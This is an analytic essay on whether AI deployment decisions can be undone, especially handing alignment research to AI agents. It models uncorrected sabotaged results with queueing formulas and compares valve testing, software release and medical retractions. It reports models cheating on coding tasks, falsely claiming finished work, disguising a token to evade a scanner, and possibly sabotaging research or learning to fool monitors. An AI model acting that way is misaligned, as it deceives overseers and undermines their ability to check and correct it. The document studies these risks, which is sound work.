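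A public model release is also easier to stop than to undo. According to *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI says its public services run on a more centralised system and that it can already take a deployment offline. The company began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within three days. Governments can also force a withdrawal. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

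By the time a company withdraws a model, people may have acted on the model's advice or trained their own models on its answers. If the company has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies. Stan adds that a large model may run in data centres around the world, some of them outside its developer's control. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the US homeland security secretary order a dangerous system to be slowed or shut down. This could stop a model sooner, but people would still have to deal with whatever it had already done.

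Handing a model the safety research is probably the hardest of these decisions to undo. The company can cut off access in seconds, but by then the model's results may have shaped training data, tests and decisions about what to study next. To reverse the decision fully, the company has to find the corrupted results, replace them and redo the work that depended on them.

The handover also affects the company's ability to notice that it has made a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if the next agent is going to do alignment research, assessing its safety requires estimating both whether it is scheming and whether people can judge its research well enough to assess the agent that follows it. If the second estimate is wrong, the company could end up relying on research it can't evaluate.

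OpenAI's three stages do not include a separate decision about this handover. Staff can give a model research work during internal deployment, or earlier, while it is still in an isolated environment. OpenAI used 10,000 agents together at the research stage to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A model can therefore influence a great deal of research without being released to the public.

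### Why trial and error may fail

Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on trial and error to correct their mistakes. Their argument has three premises:

1. Automated alignment research will contain errors that reviewers do not notice.
2. Some of these errors will come to light only when a company deploys the system.
3. Deploying a misaligned system could be catastrophic.

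If all three are true, a company might discover its most important mistake only when it is too late to recover. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that research agents must perform the difficult, judgement-heavy parts of alignment research reliably the first time.

Some evidence already supports the first premise. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished. They accept that many such errors are relatively easy to catch at present, but they worry that errors will become harder to catch as agents take on work that people find harder to check.

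The second premise depends on a difference between making AI more capable and making it safe. Someone trying to improve a model's coding can train it, measure its performance, change something and try again. Alignment researchers can't safely measure what they most want to know, so they use substitute tests and, after each round, have to judge how much they can learn from the results.

Other sciences have a similar problem to varying degrees. Bowkis and colleagues argue that repeated work corrects mistakes well in physics, where hypotheses are often easy to test, but less well in psychology. They worry that researchers may be unable to tell whether the alignment literature is mostly right or mostly wrong at a given moment.

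The third premise is clearly false for some deployments. OpenAI could still withdraw its overly flattering chatbot after it had reached a very large number of people. The premise is much more plausible for a system that could resist withdrawal or corrupt the evidence against itself. So the argument is strongest for highly capable systems and for decisions that are hard to undo, and it doesn't show that every release has to be right the first time.

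The conclusion also requires a fairly strong version of the second premise. If audits or limited trials would reveal the dangerous errors, researchers could still learn by trial and error before taking a catastrophic risk.

John Wentworth made a broader version of this argument in the 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. Wentworth argues that if this process is enough for AI alignment, humanity will probably survive anyway, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on the cases where the process fails.

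Two of those cases were already familiar in 2022. AI capabilities might jump suddenly, leaving no time for another attempt, or a model might behave well to deceive its developers. Wentworth also describes more ordinary failures. In one, a software executive rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop displaying the messages, so the dashboard looks better while the customers' problems remain. Wentworth thinks training AI on human ratings has the same flaw, because it removes only the problems people notice.

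Another example is an AI-designed fusion generator that works as promised, but nobody thinks to ask whether someone could turn it into a bomb. More ordinary tests of the generator would not help, because none of them would check for that. This kind of mistake lowers the catchable share, q, until someone thinks of the right question.

Wentworth uses leaded petrol as an example of feedback that came too slowly. It made engines run more smoothly, but the damage took decades of widespread use to appear, so a short laboratory test could not reveal it. More testing might eventually have done so, but the decision to sell the petrol came long before the evidence.

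Wentworth's essay explains how trial and error can fail, but it gives no probabilities for these cases. Wentworth considers the objection that companies hide problems all the time and humanity has survived, and answers that it was hard to wipe out humanity with twentieth-century human capabilities. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on how capable the AI system is.

### The case for trying again

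In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman is more hopeful about repeated attempts. He compares the approach to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would try to align a model and test it in many ways. If they saw signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again. They would keep monitoring after deployment and repeat the process if new warnings appeared.

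Bowman doesn't expect anyone to understand alignment thoroughly before companies want to use human-level research agents, partly because of competition. A definitive solution could take years, and developers can't count on having that long. But Bowman thinks they can probably detect dangerous misalignment before it causes harm they can't recover from. If so, researchers can learn more without a disaster than the second premise implies.

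The plan relies on about half a dozen largely independent tests, some of a model's behavior and others of its internal workings. Anthropic did something like this on a small scale with Claude 3.7. It tested partly trained versions, found that the model was gaming coding tasks, and partially fixed the problem by changing the model's training.

Bowman also writes that thorough testing might have caught essentially all the naturally occurring misalignment developers had found. This is encouraging, but the record includes only cases that someone has found, just as retraction data includes only papers whose flaws have been discovered.

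A simple calculation illustrates when trying again works well. Let p be the chance that a training attempt produces a misaligned model, and m the chance that the tests miss the problem. Suppose the tests always pass an aligned model and each attempt is independent. If the company keeps going until a model passes, the chance that it accepts a misaligned one is

pm / (pm + 1 − p).

With p = 0.5 and m = 0.05, the chance of accepting a misaligned model is about 5%. With p = 0.95 and the same tests, it is about 49%, and the company would make about ten attempts on average before one passed. If better tests reduced m to 0.01 while p stayed at 0.95, the chance would fall to about 16%.

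These figures are illustrative, and the real m may rise with each attempt. Bowman acknowledges that if developers repeatedly change a model in response to the same tests, they may select a model that evades those tests. He thinks it plausible that a company with excellent versions of all the proposed tests could repeat the process thousands of times without weakening the tests much. With only two or three tests, a few attempts could weaken them too much.

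Monitoring during training could cause a similar problem. Mowshowitz quotes the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who asked OpenAI whether it could be training the model to fool the monitor if it stops an agent that it catches hacking but lets the training run continue. Micah Carroll replied that OpenAI was trying to be careful about this but still had many details to work out.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former AI safety researcher who left the job because there seemed to be no point in doing more speculative alignment work, is more optimistic about surviving the failures that do get through. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Garriga-Alonso as saying that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK", which challenges the third premise.

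The argument is that no single new model will gain an overwhelming advantage, because new models need a lot of capital and improve relatively slowly during training, and AI progress has been smooth so far. If each model is only somewhat better than the last, people can probably still respond when one misbehaves, then use what they learn to improve the next one.

This is a good reason to expect many failures to be survivable, but people can learn from a failure only if they notice it. Smooth progress may also leave little time to correct failures. During crunch time, each model could be only slightly more capable than its predecessor while the gaps between models shrink to weeks. A company could then build several successors to a model before correcting a mistake in it.

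Other researchers interviewed by Transformer also see limits to learning by trial and error. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, values the chance to improve safeguards gradually, but described current alignment work as "easy mode" because models were not really superhuman yet. His description of models is less true in at least one field after the mathematical results of 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, expects many methods to start to fail once models are far beyond human ability. Bowman expects the bumpers approach to weaken when models become substantially better than people at reasoning about AI safety.

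### Withdrawing a model after a week, or after six months

Suppose a company uses a new model internally for a week, discovers that it is misaligned and withdraws it. The model produced 200 research results in that time, and the company has a complete record of them. It can immediately stop using all 200. Reviewing each for 90 minutes would take 300 hours, or about a week for eight reviewers. Reviewers were poor at detecting sabotage in the study by Shenoy and colleagues, so the company might do better to rerun the important experiments or discard all the results.

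Bowman and Garriga-Alonso look right in this case. The company has found a failure that its earlier tests missed, survived it and learned something useful. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model was broadly similar, and suggests that limited deployment can provide, at least for some failures, the feedback that Bowkis and colleagues consider missing.

But OpenAI's model was unusually easy to catch. When it disguised the login token, it said in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was trying to get around the scanner. If a model had hidden its intentions and behaved well for the week, the company might have given it more access.

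Now suppose the company discovers the problem after six months. At the same rate, the model has produced 5,200 results. One person would need about 195 working weeks to read them all at 90 minutes each, not counting any research by others that built on them. The model has also helped choose the training data for its successor and written some of the tests that the successor passed. Withdrawing the model would not remove its influence on the successor.

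The bumpers plan calls for going back as far as necessary. The company could return to the agent it used before the handover and repeat the six months of work. But if crunch time lasts a year, repeating that work would use up half of it, and competitors might not wait. Bowman accepts that the plan can succeed only if competition and regulation leave developers enough time.

Garriga-Alonso could still be right that the company would survive the discovery, since the successor might be only slightly more capable and people might keep control of it. But the company would have to make the discovery first, possibly using tests that the misaligned model had helped to write. Bowman concedes that developers could come to trust such models and let them sabotage research "in ways we fail to notice or unwind".

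Bowkis and colleagues' concern seems well founded for this decision. To keep a realistic chance of reversing it, the company would need to save the earlier agent, its training data and a set of tests before the handover, and make sure the new model could not alter any of them.

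## Counting the false results still believed on decision day

A company that saves the earlier agent can return to it after a bad decision. The chance that it will need to depends partly on how many false results it still believes when it decides. A standing error is a corrupted result that decision makers still believe on the day of the decision.

A formula based on standard results in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the expected number of false results still believed on decision day. The formula is an illustration, and the example's inputs are round numbers, not measurements.

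### Building the formula

Suppose a safety research programme produces 100 results a week (the output rate, r) and its agents corrupt 1% of them (the sabotage rate, s), or one a week. The company decides after 52 weeks (T), by which time the agents have corrupted 52 results. The catchable share, q, is 0.9, and the correction latency, L, is 8 weeks.

A tenth of the corrupted results, about 5.2, are of a kind that the programme's checks would never correct, so all of them are still believed on decision day.

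The other 46.8 are catchable, and the chance that each one still stands depends on its age. The simplest assumption is that a catchable error has the same chance of being corrected every week, regardless of its age. Correction times then follow an exponential distribution, and the probability that an error still stands u weeks after it was produced is e^(−u/L). This probability is 88% after one week, 37% after eight weeks and 4% after half a year. Adding up the probabilities for all the catchable errors produced over the year gives about 7.2 that are still uncorrected.

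In general, the expected number of standing errors is

N = r·s·[(1 − q)·T + q·L·(1 − e^(−T/L))].

Here r·s is the number of corrupted results a week. The term (1 − q)·T covers the uncatchable ones, which pile up for as long as the programme runs. The term q·L·(1 − e^(−T/L)) covers the catchable ones still awaiting correction, and it levels off once the programme has run for several times L. In the example,

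N = 1 × [0.1 × 52 + 0.9 × 8 × 0.998] ≈ 12.4.

Nearly a quarter of the year's 52 corrupted results are still uncorrected when the company decides. The last eight weeks account for 15% of the programme's output but about 43% of these uncorrected results. This is a problem because tests on the finished model have to come last, and the company probably cares about them most.

The catchable term is close to Little's law, in which the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time they stay. If 100 customers an hour enter a supermarket and each stays for half an hour, there are 50 customers inside on average. Here 0.9 catchable errors arrive each week and stay for 8 weeks, which gives 7.2. The factor (1 − e^(−T/L)) adjusts for the programme starting with no errors and makes almost no difference after a year.

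*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) shows that the law also holds exactly over a finite period, even if arrivals are uneven. But in that case it gives an average for a period that has already ended. As Little puts it, "we are in the measurement business, not the forecasting business." The example averages about 8.7 standing errors over the year. The number on decision day is higher because the uncatchable errors have been accumulating all year.

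The count will also vary by chance. If corrupted results arrive at random and their correction times are independent, the number still uncorrected follows a Poisson distribution. *Using infinite server queues with partial information for occupancy prediction* (Sonenberg, Volodina and colleagues, 2023) builds on this result to predict the prison population of England and Wales. Prisons must admit arrivals without a queue, and prisoners stay for different lengths of time. With a mean of 12.4, the number of uncorrected errors would usually fall between 6 and 20. A programme short of reviewers would do worse, because its errors would have to queue for correction.

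### The chance of a wrong decision, and what it costs

Most standing errors would not change the decision. Suppose 2% of results are load-bearing, or 104 of the 5,200 that the programme produces in a year. If corruption falls on results at random, the expected number of load-bearing standing errors is 12.4 × 0.02, or about 0.25. Modiano, in lecture notes for an MIT course, calls the rule behind this step the splitting property: picking items at random from a Poisson stream leaves another Poisson stream. The chance that at least one load-bearing error stands is therefore

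1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 22%.

The chance would be 65% with no corrections and 10% if the programme could correct every catchable error immediately. Slightly more than half of the remaining risk therefore comes from delay, and the rest comes from errors that the checks cannot find.

| Inputs | Standing errors | Chance that a load-bearing error stands |
|---|---|---|
| Running example (q = 0.9, L = 8 weeks) | 12.4 | 22% |
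| L = 4 weeks | 8.8 | 16% |
| L = 17 weeks, as for the badly named test file | 19.8 | 33% |
| q = 0.95 | 10.2 | 18% |
| q = 0.42 | 33.3 | 49% |

The last row is there because 0.9 may be optimistic. Across all human reviews of Shenoy and colleagues' sabotaged projects, reviewers with limited time fully identified only 14 of the 33 planted flaws. The 1% sabotage rate may be pessimistic, since AISI found no unprompted sabotage in its tests. N is proportional to s, so a rate of 0.1% would reduce the standing errors to about 1.2 and the chance of a load-bearing one to about 2%.

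The 22% figure also assumes that errors are independent, which they often won't be. If load-bearing errors came in groups of four, each group with a single shared cause, the chance of having any such errors would fall to about 6%. But if the company did have any, it would be wrong about at least four important results at once, and comparing them with each other might not reveal the problem. An agent that chose which results to corrupt could also corrupt far more of the load-bearing ones than it would by choosing at random.

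The cost of a wrong decision depends on how much of it the company can undo:

expected harm = P × (I + w × D).

P is the chance that the decision is wrong, and I is the irreversible loss if it is. w is the loss for each week a wrong decision stands, and D is the average number of weeks from the decision until the company corrects it. Since correcting a load-bearing result would change the decision, the 22% can serve as P if we ignore cases where two errors cancel out.

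In the example, 58% of the standing errors are catchable and will last another 8 weeks on average. The other 42% will last until the company replaces the model, say after a year. The overall average, D, is therefore about 26 weeks. If a wrong decision costs $1 million a week and causes no irreversible loss, the expected harm is 0.22 × 26 × $1 million, or about $6 million. If it also causes an irreversible loss of $500 million, the expected harm is about $116 million.

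In the second case, correcting the decision faster could save at most $6 million of the $116 million. The rest depends on P, which the company can reduce only before it decides. It's hard to put a sensible figure on I for losing control of an AI system, but the same point applies even more strongly there.

### Errors that have already lasted a long time

Under the exponential assumption, a catchable error that has stood for a year is expected to last another 8 weeks, the same as a new one. In practice, people tend to find the easy errors first, so the ones that survive are harder to find.

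The running example already shows some of this effect because it mixes catchable and uncatchable errors. A newly corrupted result has a 10% chance of being uncatchable. If it is still believed after half a year, that chance is about 74%, and after a full year it is about 99%.

Old results are still more trustworthy than new ones. Only about 0.14% of results that have stood for half a year are corrupted, compared with 1% of new results, so surviving the checks is evidence that a result is sound. But if an old result is corrupted, the company probably shouldn't expect its existing checks to detect it.

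Catchable errors may also differ in how long they take to correct. Sonenberg and colleagues use a Pareto distribution for prison stays, because it has a long tail: very long stays are rare, but much less rare than under an exponential distribution. For one version with a mean of 8 weeks (a shape parameter of 3), the expected time left for an error that has already stood for a weeks is

(16 + a) / 2.

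A new error lasts 8 weeks on average. One that has already lasted 8 weeks lasts another 12 on average, and one that has lasted a year lasts another 34 weeks. Falsified papers took far longer to retract when a senior researcher was implicated, and this kind of variation would produce a similar pattern.

The long tail slightly reduces the number of errors standing on decision day, from 12.4 to 12.0, because keeping the same mean requires more very quick corrections to balance the very slow ones. *The Physics of the Mt/G/∞ Queue* shows that, in general, more variable stays lead to a lower count when the arrival rate has been increasing. But the catchable errors that remain would last another 13 weeks on average, instead of 8. The long tail therefore causes harm mainly after the decision, by increasing D.

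### Hidden faults in safety equipment

Engineers already use models like this for safety equipment. A valve in a chemical plant may sit open for years and have to close in an emergency. It can stick without anyone noticing, so operators test it at regular intervals, known as proof-test intervals. If dangerous faults occur λ times a year and the tests are τ years apart, a fault appears on average halfway between two tests and stays hidden for τ/2. The share of time for which the valve would not work is then approximately

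average unavailability ≈ λ × τ / 2.

This is Little's law again, applied to faults instead of customers. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, uses the same idea. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) explains that the standard's formulas add the average repair time to half the test interval. Repair time counts because a stuck valve, like a false result, keeps doing harm after someone notices it.

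HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies the formula to an imaginary valve with 0.016 dangerous faults a year. If the plant tests it every four years, the valve is unavailable 3.2% of the time. Operators can also run a partial test every three months, which finds faults that occur at a rate of 0.009 a year but misses the other 0.007. That reduces the unavailability to

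0.009 × 0.25 / 2 + 0.007 × 4 / 2 ≈ 1.5%.

Running the partial test every hour would still leave it at 1.4%, because only the full test can find the other faults. Likewise, more frequent checks in a research programme would not remove the uncatchable share of false results, and there may be no full test that would. *Safety*, an Automation.com article, calls the engineering equivalent of q "proof test coverage", the fraction of hidden dangerous faults that a test can find.

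The basic formula assumes that faults occur at a constant rate and that λ × τ is small. It also assumes that the equipment is as good as new after each test, according to course notes from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, consider it overly optimistic to assume that tests reveal every hidden fault. Finding every fault may require operators to disturb the plant deliberately, which is often impractical or even dangerous. Alignment researchers face much the same limit on what they can safely test.

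The benefit of adding a second valve is limited because one cause can disable both. Suppose 10% of the faults in HSE's example would affect two valves at once. Under the IEC formula, a pair tested every four years and repaired quickly would be unavailable about 0.43% of the time, and shared faults would account for about three-quarters of that. Two research agents with the same weights are likely to share a much larger fraction of their faults than two valves do.

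An emergency can happen at any point between tests, so it makes sense to use the average chance that a hidden fault is present. But a company chooses its decision day, and could easily choose one just before the next round of replication, when that chance is about twice the average. For the valve tested every four years, twice the average is 6.4%.

HSE's rule of thumb is that the number of emergencies per year, multiplied by the years between tests, should be much less than 1. An average delay of 8 weeks would correspond to tests 16 weeks apart, so with one decision a year the product is about 0.3, which is not much less than 1. The uncatchable errors fail the rule completely, because no test would ever find them.

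### Faults left in software at release

Software companies face a question closer to the one about deployment: how long should they keep testing before they release a program? Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, introduced a widely used model for this. If a program has a faults in total and testers find each at a constant rate b, the expected number they have found by time t is

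m(t) = a·(1 − e^(−bt)).

The number of faults left at release is a·e^(−bt), where a is the initial number of faults, b is the detection rate and t is the time until release. With 52 faults and a detection rate of one-eighth per week, about 19 would remain after 8 weeks and 7 after 16.

The best release time balances the cost of more testing against the cost of leaving faults in the program. Let c₁ be the cost of fixing a fault before release, c₂ the higher cost of fixing it afterwards, and c₃ the cost of another week of testing. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, give the solution as

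t* = (1/b) × ln[a·b·(c₂ − c₁) / c₃].

At t*, the expected savings from finding faults in another week of testing equal the cost of that week. Suppose each of the 52 faults costs $100,000 more to fix after release than before, and a week of testing costs $50,000. The company should then test for about 20 weeks and release the program with four faults still in it.

If a rival is about to launch and each week of delay costs $650,000, the formula gives a release time of zero. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) also describes how a very high cost of testing or delay favours no testing. The arithmetic is correct, but the result holds only if c₂ includes everything that could go wrong after release. A company that left out harm to other people would stop testing too soon.

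Using the formula in real time is harder because nobody knows a or b in advance. Nagaraju and Fiondella tried it on a dataset of 397 software faults, updating their estimates as the faults came in. Releasing the program as soon as the formula indicated it was ready would have cost about 21% more than releasing it at the best time. Waiting for 20 more updates would have reduced the excess to about 5%. They also had to assume that testers had found every fault in the program, though they thought this was unlikely. The same assumption would be much more dangerous for sabotage, since an agent may be trying to hide its errors.

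*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists the model's main assumptions: every fault is equally easy to find, the rate of finding it never changes, and repairs are immediate and perfect. None of these fits research well. Some corrupted results are much harder to find than others, and people may keep using a result after it has been corrected. Reviewers may also need time to learn what a bad test looks like. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) includes S-shaped models for cases like this, where early testing is less effective.

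The Goel–Okumoto model also starts with a fixed stock of faults, whereas a research programme keeps producing new ones. The standing-error formula therefore treats each week's catchable errors as a separate batch and adds up what remains of each. It still assumes that errors do not lead to more errors.

### When later results build on a false one

A false result can produce more false results whenever someone builds on it, as happened with the badly named test file.

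Suppose each false result in use leads to another every 20 weeks on average. A new result built on a catchable error is also catchable, with its own 8-week average delay before correction, and one built on an uncatchable error is uncatchable. The running example would then end the year with about 37 false results in use, instead of 12.4. About 25 of them would come from the uncatchable errors, which have all year to spread. Catchable errors would also grow without limit if each led to more than one new false result every 8 weeks, because they would spread faster than people corrected them.

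A company could do better than this by recording which results depend on which. When it found the original mistake, it could then withdraw all the false results that came from it, as OpenAI did with its three mathematics papers.

In *Is This Correct?*, Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues (2022) study how much checking it takes to stop errors from spreading. In their model, each new piece of knowledge builds on one earlier piece, and is more likely to build on a piece that others already use. With some probability, whoever adds the new piece also checks a fixed number of steps back along the chain. If the check reaches an error, everything on the path from that error to the new piece is withdrawn.

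The model first starts with a single error and adds no new ones. If at least six in seven additions come with a check that goes back at least five steps, the error and everything built on it eventually disappear. If only a quarter or fewer come with a check, the error may survive forever, however deep the checks go. Checks that go back only two steps are not enough unless every addition comes with one. The model is very simple, so a company should not use these thresholds as targets. But they suggest that checking only the latest result and its immediate sources may be a poor way to find an old mistake.

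Research results usually depend on several earlier ones, and someone may be corrupting them on purpose. Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues (2023) model both in *Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes*. Their adversary sometimes adds a piece of knowledge, true or false, and chooses what it builds on. They prove that errors still disappear if the adversary acts rarely enough and checks are frequent and deep enough. This holds even if checks miss some errors, provided there are enough checks. But if a new piece is less likely to be checked than to contain an error, some errors may survive forever.

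This is encouraging for a programme with a low sabotage rate, since the amount of checking per result does not have to grow with the size of the literature. However, the proofs assume that a check has a reasonable chance of catching any error it reaches, and repeated checking would not remove an error that checks cannot detect. The main guarantee is also only that each error eventually disappears, with no limit on how long that takes. Brandenberger and colleagues show that the share of undetected false results stays small at any given time, but that share could still include the one result on which the company's decision depends.

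## When decisions came before corrections: three medical cases

Doctors and health agencies often have to act on research before anyone has repeated it, and some of their decisions have depended on a single untrustworthy result. The cases below concern a drug for COVID-19, heart drugs given before surgery, and a fluid given to very ill patients. They became well known because someone exposed them, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens, but they show how long a decision can remain in place after the evidence for it has been discredited.

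### Hydroxychloroquine: an eleven-day pause

On Friday 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published an observational study of nearly 100,000 hospital patients with COVID-19. The study reported that patients who took the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine died more often and developed irregular heartbeats more often. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the paper's four authors.

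At the time, the World Health Organization (WHO) was testing hydroxychloroquine in Solidarity, a large randomised trial of several treatments. According to WHO's *Temporary suspension of enrollment to the hydroxychloroquine arm of the Solidarity Trial*, the trial's executive group met the day after the paper came out and agreed to stop assigning new patients to the drug. It wrote to the investigators on the Sunday. Patients already taking hydroxychloroquine finished their course, and the rest of the trial continued. The group wanted time for a full review, which it expected by mid-June, and took no position on whether the drug was harmful.

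Other researchers found problems within a week. *Covid-19*, Mahase's news report for *The BMJ*, describes an open letter of 28 May in which 146 clinicians, statisticians and other researchers raised ten main concerns. Some of these could be identified using only public statistics. The paper had counted more hospital deaths in Australia than the whole country had recorded. For the African data to be right, hospitals working with Surgisphere would have had to account for nearly a quarter of the continent's cases and 40% of its deaths, while keeping sophisticated electronic records on their patients. The researchers had also asked which hospitals supplied the data, and the paper's authors had declined to say.

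The journal published its first correction on 29 May. It moved one hospital from Australia to Asia, which cut the number of Australian patients from 609 to 63, and stated that the findings had not changed. James Watson, an Oxford statistician who had signed the letter, told *The BMJ* that this dealt with one concern out of ten. Anyone who read only the correction might have thought the other criticisms had been resolved.

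*The Lancet* issued a formal expression of concern on 2 June. The next day, WHO announced that the hydroxychloroquine arm could resume, because the trial's safety committee had looked at the mortality data and seen no reason to change the protocol (CIDRAP, *Global COVID-19 total nears 6.5 million as WHO lifts pause*). The retraction came later, in a notice dated 5 June. In *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) explained that they had arranged an independent review of Surgisphere's database, but the company would not hand over the full dataset, citing agreements with its clients. The three withdrew the paper because they could no longer vouch for it.

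WHO therefore stopped relying on the paper two days before its retraction. It could do this because the Solidarity trial had its own patients, whose results did not depend on Surgisphere's data.

WHO's decision stood for 11 days, five before the open letter and six after it. The main harm was lost research time, and the paused trial was an important one. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19*, a meta-analysis of 28 trials, found that Solidarity and the British trial RECOVERY provided most of the evidence on hydroxychloroquine. The pause also affected more research than WHO intended. WHO advised that its decision should not affect trials of the drug as a preventive, but the UK regulator stopped enrolment in one of these, COPCOV, according to MORU, a tropical medicine research unit involved in the trial.

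Patients probably lost little from the pause itself. *COVID-19 therapeutics* reports that RECOVERY's investigators stopped enrolling patients in the hydroxychloroquine arm on 5 June, after finding that the drug did not reduce deaths in hospital. WHO ended its own hydroxychloroquine arm for the same reason on 17 June (*Solidarity clinical trial for COVID-19 treatments*, WHO, 2020). But this was partly luck, because if the drug had worked, the pause would have delayed a treatment that saved lives.

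Surgisphere's data also influenced decisions about ivermectin. Several Latin American health bodies recommended the drug for COVID-19 partly because of an April preprint that used the company's data. Retracting the *Lancet* paper on hydroxychloroquine did not correct those recommendations.

### Beta-blockers: 32 months from exposure to a new guideline

Beta-blockers slow the heart and reduce its need for oxygen, so it seemed plausible that starting them shortly before an operation would prevent heart attacks. *Quantity Over Quality* traces the popularity of this practice to DECREASE I, a Dutch trial published in 1999 by a team under Don Poldermans. The team halted the trial early, reporting an overwhelming survival benefit. American health-quality bodies then began promoting the treatment, and Poldermans ran further DECREASE trials, including one that reported a benefit for patients at intermediate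 risk.

In 2008 a much larger trial, POISE, with 8,351 patients, suggested the opposite. Patients who started the beta-blocker metoprolol had fewer non-fatal heart attacks than those on placebo (3.6% against 5.1%). But they had twice as many strokes, and more of them died (3.1% against 2.3%).

The European Society of Cardiology nevertheless recommended the treatment in its *Guidelines for pre-operative cardiac risk assessment and perioperative cardiac management* (Poldermans, Bax et al., 2009). The recommendation was class I, the strongest level, for patients with heart disease having high-risk surgery. Poldermans had produced much of the favourable evidence and also chaired the task force that judged it. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in the later stage of automated research, when agents do the experiments and increasingly write the safety assessments as well.

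Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam dismissed Poldermans in November 2011. CardioExchange's *Prominent Dutch Cardiovascular Researcher Fired for Scientific Misconduct* (2011) reports that the hospital's investigators had found fictitious data in one study and serious errors in others. The hospital's final report, covered in CardioExchange's *Erasmus Medical Center Releases Final Report on Cardiovascular Research Scandal* (2012), raised further concerns about fabrication because the investigators could not find some patients' files. Poldermans apologised for carelessness but denied fraud, saying that water had damaged some records and the hospital had thrown out others. Both sides agreed that the misconduct had not harmed any patient's health. That may be true of the trial participants, but far more people had surgery while the guideline was in force.

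The guideline stayed in place after the trials lost their credibility. In August 2013 the European Society of Cardiology and its American counterparts advised doctors not to start beta-blockers routinely before surgery, but the class I recommendation stood until 31 July 2014 (Cole and Francis, 2014, *Perioperative β blockade*).

| | Surgisphere | DECREASE |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 22 May 2020 | 1999 (first trial) |
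| Decision | 23 May 2020: WHO pauses a trial arm | 2009: European guideline |
| Exposure | 28 May 2020: open letter | November 2011: Poldermans dismissed |
| Reversal | 3 June 2020: WHO lifts the pause | August 2013: interim advice; August 2014: new guideline |
| Time the decision stood before exposure | 5 days | About 2 years |
| Time it stood after exposure | 6 days | 21 months to the interim advice, 32 to the new guideline |

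The 2014 reversal was partial. The European Society of Cardiology's *2014 ESC/ESA Guidelines on non-cardiac surgery* (2014) still allowed doctors to consider starting beta-blockers for some high-risk patients. By 2022, the society's guideline recommended against starting them routinely, according to Medicom's *Cardiovascular assessment and management of patients undergoing non-cardiac surgery* (2022).

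### How many deaths?

The best-known estimate comes from a meta-analysis that Cole, Francis and others at Imperial College London published in *Heart* in 2013. They pooled nine randomised trials in which patients started either a beta-blocker or a placebo before non-cardiac surgery. They excluded the DECREASE trials. The main outcome was death from any cause within 30 days, or before leaving hospital if a trial did not report 30-day deaths.

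Of the 5,264 patients assigned to beta-blockers, 162 died, compared with 129 of the 5,265 on placebo. The pooled risk ratio was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.60), meaning a 27% higher risk of death with beta-blockers. Of the 291 deaths, 226 occurred in POISE.

British surgeons perform almost 2.5 million intermediate- or high-risk procedures a year, and 47,286 of the patients die within 30 days. If beta-blockers raise the risk of death by 27%, not starting them lowers it by 21% (1 − 1/1.27), and 21% of 47,286 is about 10,000. The BMJ reported that figure in *Use of β blockers during surgery may have caused 10 000 deaths*.

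The Imperial group had written "up to 10 000", and the "up to" matters because the calculation assumes that doctors started all these patients on beta-blockers because of the guideline. If that were true of only 10% of them, and their risk was otherwise the same as everyone else's, the figure would be about 1,200 deaths a year. Even if every patient took the drug, the trials' confidence interval would range from about 500 to 18,000 deaths a year. Francis told Journal Watch (2013) that there was no reliable way to assess the extent of the damage.

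In January 2014, Cole and Francis published an article on the *European Heart Journal*'s website estimating that the guideline might have caused 800,000 deaths in Europe. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Les bêtabloquants en préopératoire font encore polémique* reports that the journal took it down within 48 hours and that the editor explained it still needed editorial review.

Medical Xpress' *Beta blockers and perioperative care* (2014) summarises the objections that the journal's editors then raised. They argued that POISE dominated the meta-analysis and had given very high doses immediately before surgery, which the European guideline did not recommend. A large patient registry also seemed to support beta-blockers, at least outside vascular surgery. DECREASE I had never been retracted, so its validity was uncertain but not disproved.

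The Imperial group had already answered the point about the dose. POISE used slow-release metoprolol, and the body absorbs less of it, so 100 mg was equivalent to about 75 mg a day of the ordinary drug, a fairly conventional amount. The group also noted that the main evidence for a gentler dosing schedule came from DECREASE itself.

The objection about timing is stronger. *Perioperative beta blockade in noncardiac surgery* (2014), a systematic review in *Circulation*, concluded that starting beta-blockers a day or less before surgery prevents non-fatal heart attacks but increases strokes and deaths. Without DECREASE, there was too little evidence to judge starting them two or more days before, which was the kind of schedule the European guideline recommended. So there is decent evidence that starting late is dangerous, but the death estimates apply that evidence to patients who may have started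 earlier.

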